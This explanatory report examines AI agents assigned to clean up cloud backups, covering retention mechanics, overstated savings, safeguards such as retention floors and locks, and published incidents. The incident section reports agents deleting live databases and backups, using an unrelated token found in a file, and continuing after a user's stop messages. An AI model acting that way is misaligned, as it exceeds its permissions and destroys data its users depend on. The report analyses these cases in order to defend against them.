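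AWS Backup plans leave the most time to correct a mistaken retention cut, but the savings arrive slowly. If the owner of the example database cuts retention from 35 days to 7, one old backup expires each day and one new backup replaces it. The total stays at 35 for the first week, then falls by one a day until it reaches 7 on day 35.

An agent that has to reduce this month's bill might therefore conclude that the change didn't work. AWS's *Backup and tag edits* describes a second method, changing the expiry of an existing backup. If the agent did this to the 28 oldest backups, the owner would lose the weeks in which someone could have noticed the mistake.

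In November 2025, AWS's documentation for its China regions described a delay when the retention period for continuous backups was shortened. After a cut from 35 days to 20, the service would keep 35 days of backups until 15 days had passed, to protect against data loss. By June 2026, AWS had replaced that explanation with a statement that the change takes effect when the next backup finishes. It is unclear whether AWS removed the delay or only rewrote the description. An agent whose language model was trained on the older version could promise a grace period that may no longer exist.

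AWS says that a change to the retention period for RDS automated backups takes effect as soon as possible if both the old and new periods are non-zero. AWS warns that switching to or from zero causes an outage, which somebody will probably notice, but it gives no such warning for a cut from 35 days to 7. Its description of the setting doesn't cover what happens to the backups from days 8 to 35, so an owner should assume that they will be deleted. If the period is set to zero and backups are later turned on again, AWS says the owner can restore only to times after backups resumed.

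A retention cut can also limit recovery after a later database cleanup. AWS lets customers keep automated backups after they delete a database, but AWS's *Retaining automated backups* explains that these backups cover only the retention period in force at the time of deletion and can't be modified afterwards. If an agent cuts the period to seven days and later deletes the database as idle, the owner has at most seven days of automated backups to restore from and can't lengthen the period.

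S3 expiry rules apply to existing objects as well as new ones. According to AWS's *Managing the lifecycle of objects*, adding a rule that expires objects after 30 days causes S3 to queue every existing object older than that for removal. Those objects can include long-term database backups, which AWS lists among the things customers keep in S3. Billing stops as soon as an object qualifies for expiry, even if S3 hasn't deleted it yet.

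A bucket policy controls access to a storage area in S3, but even one that denies every action to everyone doesn't stop a lifecycle rule from deleting objects. Harness lists only permission to read and write lifecycle settings as necessary for its S3 lifecycle recommendation, not permission to delete objects. An agent that can edit lifecycle rules can cause objects to be deleted even if an administrator has denied it permission to delete them.

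### The savings are smaller than they look

Suppose an agent proposes cutting the example database's retention from 35 days to 7. The database holds 2,000 GB, so the agent might multiply that by the 28 snapshots it would remove:

28 × 2,000 GB × $0.05 = $2,800 a month

This can't be right, because all 35 snapshots together cost only $168 a month. The snapshots share most of their blocks, and the seven that remain still need those blocks. Removing the oldest 28 frees only the 40 GB of old versions that each one leaves behind:

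28 × 40 GB × $0.05 = $56 a month

The first figure is fifty times too high. This is an easy mistake to make because the inventory lists the size of the original disk, not the space a deletion would free. A tool that works from the bill can also overestimate savings. Harness estimates them by adding up what each resource cost over the past 30 days. If the bill assigns the full 2,000 GB to the oldest snapshot, the 28 snapshots account for 3,080 GB, or $154 a month, but deleting them moves most of that cost to the oldest remaining snapshot.

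AWS's *Recommended actions* explains that when Compute Optimizer estimates the saving from deleting an idle disk, it calculates the cost of the new safety snapshot from the disk's full size, although the real cost depends on the blocks that the snapshot adds. This overestimates the snapshot's cost and so understates the saving from deleting the disk. Using disk size to estimate the saving from deleting snapshots makes that saving look too large.

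Managed databases share storage between backups in a similar way. AWS's *Understanding Amazon Aurora backup storage usage* gives an example with seven days of backups for a database that starts at 100 GB and records 135 GB of changes. The backups use 235 GB, while seven full copies would use at least 700 GB. AWS then subtracts a free allowance equal to the database's latest size, 200 GB, so the customer pays for 35 GB.

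In the example, deleting any or all of the 33 snapshots between the oldest and the newest frees no space. An estimate based on full disk size would predict a saving of $3,300 a month, but the owner would save nothing. A real database rewrites some blocks more than once, so deleting the snapshots would free some space. The owner would still lose 33 restore dates and save far less than the estimate.

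Whether $56 is worth saving depends on what the older copies protect. Suppose that needing a copy between 8 and 35 days old and not having one would cost the company $200,000, perhaps because staff would have to rebuild corrupted records by hand. Keeping those copies costs 12 × $56 = $672 a year. Keeping them pays if the expected loss is higher than that:

yearly chance × $200,000 > $672

yearly chance > 0.34%

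The break-even chance is about once in 300 years. If the saving is mistakenly put at $2,800 a month, the copies appear to cost $33,600 a year, and the break-even chance rises to 16.8%, or about once in six years. Few owners expect to need an old copy that often, so even a careful manager relying on the inflated figure could delete copies that are well worth keeping.

The break-even chance depends on both the storage price and the size of the loss. CloudZero gives a price of $0.095 per GB-month for RDS snapshots, which would raise the real saving to about $106 a month and the break-even chance to 0.64%. If losing the copies would cost only $5,000, as it might for a test database, the break-even chance at the original price would be 13.4%, and deleting them would probably be sensible. The loss is the hardest number to estimate, and it doesn't appear on the storage bill.

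### The savings and the loss fall on different people

Datadog says it automatically adds the savings from its automations' deletions to the customer's total realised savings. AWS Compute Optimizer charts the estimated monthly savings from completed actions, which AWS warns are not actual savings. It calculates these estimates at the time of the change, so a failed restore months later doesn't reduce them.

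The loss is rare and often appears late. If the true yearly chance of needing one of the example database's older copies is 2%, about six times the break-even chance, deleting them is a bad decision. It saves $672 a year and creates an expected loss of $4,000 a year. Yet the company has a 94% chance of getting through three years without a loss, and during that time the person who made the cut can report a saving every month. If the loss comes, the cost of recovery may fall on another team's budget.

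People who prune backups by hand face the same incentive. In a bug report from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, an engineer writes about snapshots whose machine image no longer exists, "I can't think of a good reason to keep it around". In the same comment, the engineer counts 10,931 orphaned snapshots and estimates that storing them costs $174,953 a year. The engineer may well have been right, since companies can often rebuild machine images, but the reasoning is close to Harness' rule for snapshots without a disk.

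Wise says individual engineers are also "terrified of deleting things" because they see an unlimited risk of breaking a working system and no reward for saving $50 a month. He wants cost-cutting to run in the background like a computer's automatic memory cleanup, so he built his agent to make deletion safer, with approvals and a way to undo each action. The reluctance he describes leaves a lot of waste in place, but it also protects copies whose value nobody has written down.

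Agents and automated rules also work faster than people and on a larger scale. A person using Compute Optimizer can apply up to 10 recommended actions at a time. According to AWS, a rule can run every day across many accounts, and if its author sets no criteria, it applies all the selected types of action. A person can roll back only 10 events at a time, so reversing 600 mistaken disk deletions would take 60 batches. AWS also promotes its FinOps Agent as able to handle several tasks at once without constant human direction.

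Agents also often have less local knowledge. The engineer who moved the accounting system in the timeline might remember that the old invoices stayed behind, while a cleanup agent may have only the inventory and a recommendation. For some recommendations, Datadog provides a prompt describing the resource and the suggested change, which customers can paste into a coding agent. The agent therefore starts by assuming that the resource is wasteful.

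This disadvantage is avoidable. Engineers also leave and forget things, and in Javed's case nobody had thought about the old script for thirteen months. Unlike a rule based only on age, a language-model agent can read migration plans, support tickets and snapshot descriptions. It could know more about a snapshot than any current employee, but only if the company wrote down why the snapshot was kept, gave the agent access to that record and told it to check before deleting anything.

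## What has gone wrong when agents were given cleanup tasks?

In most of the losses that users have made public, the agent deleted the wrong thing. Someone wanted duplicates, temporary files or a test folder gone, and the agent removed a live database or a folder of personal files. This differs from poor judgement, where the agent works on the right collection but deletes items the user needed, and from deleting things without being asked. Telling an agent to delete only on request guards against unrequested deletions, but the owner of a cleanup agent has already asked it to delete things.

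| Date | Task | What the agent deleted | What came back | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Suggest which emails to archive or delete | Hundreds of emails | Not stated | The inbox's owner, Summer Yue |
| 26 February 2026 | Remove duplicate cloud resources at DataTalks.Club | The live system, its database and the automated snapshots | The database, from a snapshot that AWS still held | The founder, Alexey Grigorev |
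| 24 April 2026 | Routine work in PocketOS's test environment | The live database and its backups | A three-month-old copy, then all the data, according to the hosting company | The founder, Jer Crane, and the hosting company, Railway |
| August 2026 | Make a backup | A user's profile folder | Not stated | A Reddit user |
| August 2026 | Build a tool that clears temporary files | A home directory of 700 GB | Most of it, from scattered copies | The owner, Sebastien Guillemot |
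| September 2026 | Rebuild a test copy of a software project | 48,218 live files | Nothing reported | A Reddit user whose post is now gone |
| October 2026 | Unknown | Possibly the finished edit of a television season | Nothing, though the raw footage survived | Unnamed newspaper sources, whom the broadcaster contradicts |

### DataTalks.Club: the list changed before the deletion

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, manages the course platform on AWS with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes every resource listed there.

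On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a second website to the same setup. According to Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Claude recommended keeping the two projects apart, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and started building everything again. He stopped it partway and told Claude to find the new duplicates and delete only those. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that he told Claude not to touch production and to show him the list before deleting anything.

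While Claude removed duplicates one by one, Grigorev copied across an archive containing the old state file. Claude unpacked the archive, overwriting the current state file, so Terraform's record now listed the live platform. Claude then proposed running "destroy" because it would be simpler than deleting each item separately. Grigorev writes that he didn't stop it, and in the interview he recalls agreeing. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application.

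The "destroy" command was a reasonable way to remove the duplicates until the state file changed. Grigorev let it run without knowing that its target had changed too. Even a correct list of duplicates wouldn't have protected him then, because the command worked from the state file.

The automated snapshots were also deleted, although nobody had told Claude to remove them. AWS's support staff found that the request sent to AWS was to delete everything. Grigorev says in the interview that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups. That isn't always true, because customers can choose to keep the automated ones, but a person or agent thinking only about the database can easily overlook that option.

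Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS costs, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. He couldn't have relied on the snapshot in a recovery plan because he had no way to find or restore it himself.

Other accounts simplify the story. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not why "destroy" reached the live system. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records the loss but omits the restoration. A count of permanent losses based on that database would wrongly include this one.

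### Paths that led to the wrong files

The other wrong-target cases involve ordinary files on one computer. In December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude had deleted their home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. Docker, which makes software that isolates programs from the rest of a computer, says the user had asked Claude to clean up an old code repository. According to Claude's explanation of the log, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the deletion command named three folders and then "~/", shorthand for the whole home directory.

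In August 2026, another Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to make a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's real profile folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and deleted it. Windows normally writes the folder's location as "C:\Users", but the agent was working in a Unix-style program that writes it as "/c/Users". This case comes closest to the problem of telling a spare copy from the only copy, although the agent was looking at a folder path, not a list of backups.

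In *Bad news*, the software developer Guillemot (2026) recounts asking Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to stop agents from filling his disk with temporary files by giving each agent its own temporary area and clearing it afterwards. He called the first script too complicated, and Fable began a critical review of its own design that he hadn't requested. The review set off Anthropic's safety software, which moved the work to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

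Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could cause a deletion to remove data stored elsewhere. It wrote a deletion script that was supposed to refuse anything outside that folder, then tested the script by aiming it at Guillemot's home directory.

Guillemot says the deletion happened because the script failed the test. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* instead reports that the check correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but the cleanup step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory anyway. If this is right, the safeguard worked, and the damage came from a deletion that didn't pass through it.

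The temporary files survived. Guillemot recovered most of his data from GitHub (a site that stores code), local version history, session logs and fragments on the disk, which OpenAI's Codex agent helped piece together. Tom's Hardware suggests the switch to a less capable model contributed, but this is a guess.

A few weeks later, the danger that Opus 4.8 had noticed caused a larger loss. A developer told Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. One of the eleven jobs was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but lead to other locations, in this case the live files.

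According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the cleanup followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. Only about 7,300 of those were supposed to be deleted, and the rest, about 87%, were live. The cleanup also destroyed the stored versions that Git, the project's version-tracking software, needed to restore them. Git could still list thousands of filenames but couldn't recover the files' contents. TechRadar reports no recovery, and its account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

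Claude features in most of these cases, but that doesn't show it is more dangerous than its competitors, because nobody has published how many cleanups each product carries out. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes Codex wiping about 240 GB after the user asked it to move some source code to a drive with more room. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, blames the wipe on an agent that suspected a build folder still had files in it. Nobody has independently confirmed either report.

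An agent that deletes snapshots by identifier won't follow a Windows junction, but it can work from an outdated list. If it lists unused snapshots on Monday and deletes them on Thursday, it may remove one that somebody started depending on in between.

### Summer Yue's inbox: a date limit replaced her judgement

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her own computer, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what followed.

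The arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more text. Yue believes her instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting, and one of its commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. She sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, three of them telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

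Yue hadn't approved any deletion, so her case is partly one of unrequested action. It also comes closest to a failure of judgement, because the agent was working on the right inbox but chose what to delete by a crude rule. Cost tools also use a crude rule when they select snapshots by age. The keep list protected only the emails already on it. Yue's posts don't show how many of the deleted emails she needed, so it's unclear how bad the selection was.

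Her small test also missed the cause of the failure, and repeating it would not have helped, because an inbox that fits comfortably in the conversation never triggers compaction. A company that tries a cleanup agent on 20 snapshots before giving it 9,000 could be misled in the same way.

### PocketOS: nobody asked for a deletion

PocketOS makes software for rental businesses, mainly car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the loss of its live database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in staging, a test version of the company's system, when it ran into a problem with access credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

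The agent found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the deletion of live volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

Writing on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab agrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The two sides, which both have an interest in where the blame falls, disagree about the token. Crane claims that every Railway token has full permissions, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

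About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data in the database, according to Abdelwahab, and now makes such deletions reversible for 48 hours. Another AI-generated entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, also omits the recovery.

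Crane treats the agent's written apology as a confession. In it, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. A language model generated this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. If the explanation is accurate, the agent made a deletion the user had not requested and was also wrong about what it would affect.

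A check for unrequested actions suits a case like this one. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) describes how OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs that it is operating outside the user's instructions, including destructive changes the user didn't request. The monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. It would have much less to detect if a user asked a cleanup agent to delete old snapshots and the agent deleted the last copy of some invoices with them, because the agent would be doing what the user asked.

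The agents' commands removed every copy of the data that DataTalks.Club and PocketOS could see, and their consoles showed no usable backup. Both got their data back from their providers.

### The Challenge: the agent's role is unknown

In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a new season of the reality competition *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the finished edit, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

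TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, TV4's programme director denied that an AI agent had acted independently, and the channel's investigation then blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. An agent could still have deleted the edit as reported, since giving it too much access or pointing it at the wrong folder would also be a human error. Tom's Hardware found no reports of what the agent's job was, so the type of failure can't be determined.

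The programme director herself blamed the failed backup, so it is better established than the agent's part in the deletion. Mastiff still has the raw footage, but Aftonbladet estimates that several hundred days of editing work are gone.

### What the developers' tests measure

Incident reports can't show how often cleanups fail, because few people write about the ones that go well. Developers run their own tests and publish some results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks.

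Anthropic's results on destructive actions in production systems improved sharply over a few model generations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a failure rate of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS case) and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

If an agent has an independent 0.8% chance of failure in each situation like those in the test, it would have about a 55% chance of failing at least once in 100 of them. Everyday work may be easier or harder than the test, so this isn't a forecast for any particular company.

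According to the same notes, Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model's reckless behaviour came from trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means rather than from hidden goals. This explanation fits most of the incidents above. For example, Guillemot's agent was testing a safety measure, and the agent that deleted a user's profile was trying to correct its own mistake.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes reckless and destructive actions as "substantially reduced" compared with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 later deleted Guillemot's home directory, but one incident can't disprove a lower rate. Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

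OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. In the system card, it calls Astra "significantly less likely" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss. After the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI also built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's announcement of Astra reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

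The 0% is a good result for the failure OpenAI was testing. It would have been relevant to PocketOS, where the agent used a token unrelated to its task. But an agent could score 0% and still delete every yearly archive in an account if someone had authorised it to delete snapshots there.

A test of backup pruning would have to ask the agent to delete backups and score which ones it chose. It could give the agent an inventory that mixes leftovers with last surviving copies, and put the reasons for keeping some of them in tickets or migration plans. A single accuracy figure would mislead. If 10 of 1,000 snapshots were needed, an agent that deleted all 1,000 would be 99% accurate but would have destroyed every needed copy. An agent that deleted nothing would lose no data but save no money. The test would need to report separately the share of needed copies lost and the share of waste removed,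 which a general failure rate for destructive actions doesn't show.

### No retention agent among the cases

At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the backups disappeared along with the database. In the other incidents, the agents deleted original files, emails or, according to the disputed account from Sweden, a finished edit. None of these incidents involved an agent that destroyed needed backups while following a company's instructions to manage backup retention.

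This is weak evidence that retention work is safe. Most of the victims noticed their loss within minutes or hours, because a website stopped working or a folder vanished. A company that prunes the wrong snapshot may not find out for months or years. By then the agent's session may be over, and the company may record the problem as a failed restore. The company may also have good reasons to keep the loss private, while a developer who loses a home directory can get sympathy and advice by posting about it.

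A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that no losses had occurred, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 200 companies had each let an agent cut retention too far, and each then had a 2% chance of needing a deleted copy within a year. About four would suffer a loss. If one in ten losses became public, there would still be about a 67% chance of no public case that year. The number of companies, the 2% and the one in ten are all assumptions. The true number of companies may be much smaller, since some products, such as AWS's FinOps Agent, can't delete snapshots at all.

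The absence of reported losses doesn't show that losses are going unnoticed, either. An agent that checks tickets before deleting might cause fewer losses than the scripts it replaces. To find out, companies would have to record what their agents delete and compare it with later restore requests, including failed ones.

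## Why not forbid the agent to delete backups at all?

Nobody knows how often cleanup agents destroy copies that a company needs, so a cautious company might forbid them to delete any backup. It could withhold the delete permission from the agent, or lock the backups so that nobody can delete them.

### The case for a ban

A lock is stronger than withholding delete permission because it applies to every identity. Withholding permission works only while the agent uses the identity the company gave it, and the PocketOS agent deleted a live volume with a token it found in an unrelated file.

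AWS offers two such locks. Vault Lock protects the vaults where AWS Backup keeps recovery points, and snapshot lock protects individual EBS snapshots. Both have a governance mode, in which people with the right permission can lift the lock, and a compliance mode, in which nobody can lift it once any cooling-off period has ended. When a vault is locked in compliance mode, AWS denies deletion requests even from the root user, which has full control of the account, and AWS can't remove the lock either. AWS says this leaves a way to restore data even after an intruder has taken over the whole account.

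The best argument for such a lock is that it requires no trust in the agent. Even if the agent has the wrong path, an outdated list or a stolen password, the backup will still be there. Keeping every backup can also be cheap relative to the risk. The example database's 28 older snapshots cost $672 a year, against a possible loss of $200,000.

Even a compliance lock doesn't fully protect a snapshot. According to AWS's *Considerations for Amazon EBS snapshot lock*, a customer can still delete a locked snapshot's encryption key, which makes the snapshot unreadable. Closing the account also removes locked snapshots after 90 days. An agent that must not destroy backups therefore shouldn't be able to delete keys or close accounts.

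### Keeping everything costs more each day

If the ban covers only the agent, lifecycle rules still remove scheduled copies, and only the copies those rules miss pile up. If it covers all deletion, each daily snapshot adds $2 to the example database's monthly bill. After a year the bill is $828 a month instead of $168, and after three years it is $2,288.

A lock set for too long is also very hard to correct. In AWS re:Post's *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a customer reports that a backup in a locked vault meant for six-day retention was mistakenly set to be kept forever. The vault's setting did not override the backup's own. If the cooling-off period has passed, the only remedy the replies offer is to close the AWS account, which would delete all the other backups too.

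Customers can guard against this by setting a maximum retention period on a vault lock as well as a minimum. AWS Backup then fails any new job with a longer retention period. AWS's example sets a minimum of five weeks and a maximum of seven. The maximum doesn't affect copies already in the vault, so someone has to look for any marked "Always" before the cooling-off period ends. That period is at least three days for a vault. For a single snapshot it is optional and lasts at most 72 hours, according to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lock concepts*. Oracle's *Snapshot Locks* gives a default of 14 days.

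A cleanup agent shouldn't have permission to set compliance locks either. Snapshot locks can last up to 36,500 days, and once a compliance lock takes full effect, the customer can only extend it. If an agent entered 1,400 days instead of 14, the owner of the example database would have to keep that snapshot for nearly four years, paying up to $100 a month once newer snapshots no longer shared its blocks.

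### The law can require deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long organisations may keep information about people. Under Article 5(1)(e), they may keep it in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, including when the organisation no longer needs it. The UK has its own version of the GDPR.

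These rules are awkward to apply to backups. A snapshot copies the blocks of a disk, so a company can't easily remove one customer's record from it. Regulators differ on what they expect instead.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Right to erasure* that a valid request covers backups as well as live systems, but accepts that the data may stay in a backup until the organisation overwrites it. Until then, the organisation must put the data "beyond use", which means holding the backup only until it is replaced on an established schedule and using the data for nothing else. It must also tell the person what will happen to the backup copies.

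Poland's regulator is stricter. According to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*, the regulator said in its November 2025 bulletin that organisations must delete the data from backup copies too, and should use backup systems that make this possible.

Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has not settled what that means for backups. It says it may issue guidance. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on replies from 764 organisations to 32 regulators. Half of the responding regulators raised concerns about backups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for erasing data from them. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup may be unwise. In that case it wants the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and, as far as possible, apply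 them again to any system it restores.

France's regulator, the CNIL, has been enforcing the right to erasure more generally. It issued two formal notices during the same exercise, according to IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop*. It also fined the company EXTIA €300,000, according to Certyneo's *CNIL : 300 000 € d'amende contre EXTIA*. EXTIA had ignored or mishandled more than three quarters of the 265 erasure requests it received in 2024, but the case did not involve backups.

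A permanent ban on deletion fits badly even with the ICO's lenient position, because it leaves no schedule for deleting old copies. With 35-day retention, a record the company erases from the live database today is gone from every snapshot in about five weeks. If the company never deletes snapshots, the record stays in the old ones permanently, and restoring one brings back the data of everyone who has asked for erasure since.

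### The law can also require keeping

Article 17 has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to defend a legal claim. The ICO gives the example of a former employee who asks for complete erasure. The employer can refuse because it must still report salary details to the tax authority.

Some sectors have fixed retention periods. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep some records for at least six years and others for at least three. Cohasset Associates has assessed both of AWS's locks for use under that rule.

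A legal hold also overrides a company's normal deletion schedule. AWS Backup supports these holds, and according to AWS re:Post, nobody can delete the recovery points a hold covers until someone cancels the hold.

An agent can therefore break the law by deleting too little or too much. Applying the longest retention period to everything doesn't solve this. The EDPB criticises one organisation that did this because it couldn't tell which period applied to which data.

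It helps to separate backups from archives, as Jisc's *GDPR* (2017) does. Jisc, which provides digital services to UK universities, says a backup should cover everything, but an organisation needs each one only for a short time. Records that the law requires a company to keep for six years can go into an archive with its own rules, so the company doesn't have to keep every daily snapshot that long.

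### Someone else will do the deleting

If the agent can't delete backups, a person or a script will eventually have to. That may be an improvement if the person knows the systems and checks each copy. It is worse if an engineer with administrator rights deletes everything on a list the agent prepared, because the agent's choices are then carried out with wider permissions and perhaps fewer checks. A governance lock has a similar weakness, because someone who finds it in the way can remove it, clear out the vault and forget to put the lock back.

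A ban on only the delete command also leaves the agent free to shorten retention periods and edit lifecycle rules, which can destroy far more.

### A retention floor

Locking each backup for a limited time is better than forbidding the agent to delete any. The storage service enforces a minimum retention period, called a retention floor, on everyone, including the agent. The agent can propose deleting a backup only after that period ends.

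Suppose the owner of the example database locks every new snapshot for 14 days in compliance mode. Of the 35 daily snapshots, the newest 14 are untouchable and the other 21 are open to proposals. If the agent gets all 21 wrong, the owner still has two weeks of daily copies. The most it can save is:

21 × 40 GB × $0.05 = $42 a month

Cutting retention to 7 days would have saved $56, so the floor costs the owner $14 a month in lost savings.

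The floor would have prevented the mistake in the earlier example, where an agent deleted the newest clean snapshot before anyone noticed the corrupted records. That snapshot was six days old, so AWS would have rejected the request, and the lock would still have been in place when somebody noticed the corruption five days later.

Because the lock is short, it also avoids most of the objections to a ban. The agent can still delete old copies, personal data can expire on schedule, and an unwanted lock expires after two weeks. AWS suggests trying a configuration in governance mode before using compliance mode. Whichever mode the company chooses, the agent must not be able to change the minimum retention period.

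Vault Lock does not produce the same 14/21 split. Its minimum sets the shortest retention period that a new backup may have. Once the backup exists, the lock protects it until its own retention period ends. If the owner put the 35 copies in a locked vault with 35-day retention and a 14-day minimum, the agent could delete none of them early and could influence only future backups.

Vault Lock can also cause new backups to stop when an agent cuts costs. If the agent changes the retention period in the backup plan to 7 days and the vault's minimum is longer, new backup jobs fail. Old copies keep expiring with no new ones to replace them, so somebody needs to receive an alert when a backup job fails.

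A retention floor doesn't protect a last copy that is older than the floor. In the invoice timeline, only a floor of more than six months would have saved the snapshot.

### How long should the floor be?

The retention period should depend on how long the company takes to notice that something is wrong. Jisc applies the same test to backups in general, saying an organisation should keep them for as long as it would take "to discover the destruction". Incident records, bug reports and old restore requests contain information about this, but the storage bill does not.

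Suppose the owner of the example database finds records of eight past faults, which staff discovered 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 11 days after they began. With a 14-day floor, the oldest locked snapshot is always at least 13 days old, so staff would have had a clean locked copy for every fault, with at least two days to spare in the slowest case.

Eight faults are a small sample, though. Even if 31% of the company's faults took more than 14 days to discover, there would be about a 5% chance that none of these eight did. The records are probably also biased toward faults discovered early, because a fault discovered after the last clean copy had expired may be recorded as a failed restore or not at all. It therefore makes sense to add a margin. For the example database, each extra day adds at most $2 a month, so a 30-day floor would cost at most $32 a month more than a 14-day one.

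Different data may need different minimum retention periods. A broken website is obvious within hours, while an error in the accounts might stay hidden until the year-end audit. For personal data, the law also sets an upper limit, since a minimum longer than the company can justify would prevent it from deleting data it ought to erase.

### Moving old copies to cheaper storage

The agent can propose archiving copies above the floor instead of deleting them. The archive tier costs less per gigabyte but holds only full copies, and the table shows how this affects the example database's monthly bill.

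| What the agent archives | Saved in standard storage | Charged for the archive | Change in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 21 snapshots above the floor | $42 | $525 | Up $483 |
| The only snapshot of a deleted disk holding 2,000 GB | $100 | $25 | Down $75 |

Archiving the 21 snapshots would nearly quadruple the bill, from $168 to $651. Reversing the mistake the next day would still leave a 90-day minimum charge of about $1,575 for the 21 copies.

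The archive costs a quarter of the standard price, so archiving a snapshot saves money only if it frees more than a quarter of the snapshot's full size in standard storage. An agent can check this before proposing anything. AWS's *Guidelines and best practices for archiving Amazon EBS snapshots* says to list the blocks that changed between the previous snapshot and this one, then those that changed between this one and the next. Blocks on both lists belong to this snapshot alone, and each takes up 512 KiB. In AWS's example, 9,950 such blocks come to about 4.85 GiB. The same calculation would keep an agent from overstating how much deleting a single snapshot saves.

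The archive works best for the copies that are hardest to judge, such as the last snapshot of a disk that no longer exists. If the company in the invoice timeline had archived that snapshot in May, the engineer could have restored it in October. Such a restore can take up to 72 hours, according to AWS's *Considerations and limitations for archiving Amazon EBS snapshots*, and incurs the retrieval fee. The delay and the fee are minor drawbacks compared with having to guess whether anyone needs the copy. Archiving does not satisfy an erasure request, because the company still holds the data.

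Archiving can also do harm without deleting anything. AWS lets customers archive locked snapshots, and Vault Lock doesn't block the EC2 command that changes a snapshot's storage tier. An agent could move all 14 protected copies into the archive, and the company could then wait up to three days for a restore during an outage. The company should deny the agent that command for any snapshot below the floor. AWS also advises keeping the newest snapshot of a disk in standard storage.

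## Who should propose, check, approve and carry out a deletion?

A retention floor protects recent copies no matter who asks to delete them. Somebody still has to choose which of the other copies to delete. At PocketOS, one agent using one token chose the target and destroyed it in nine seconds. Separation of duties means dividing a dangerous task so that no identity, meaning any person or program with its own permissions, can complete it alone.

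### Two keys

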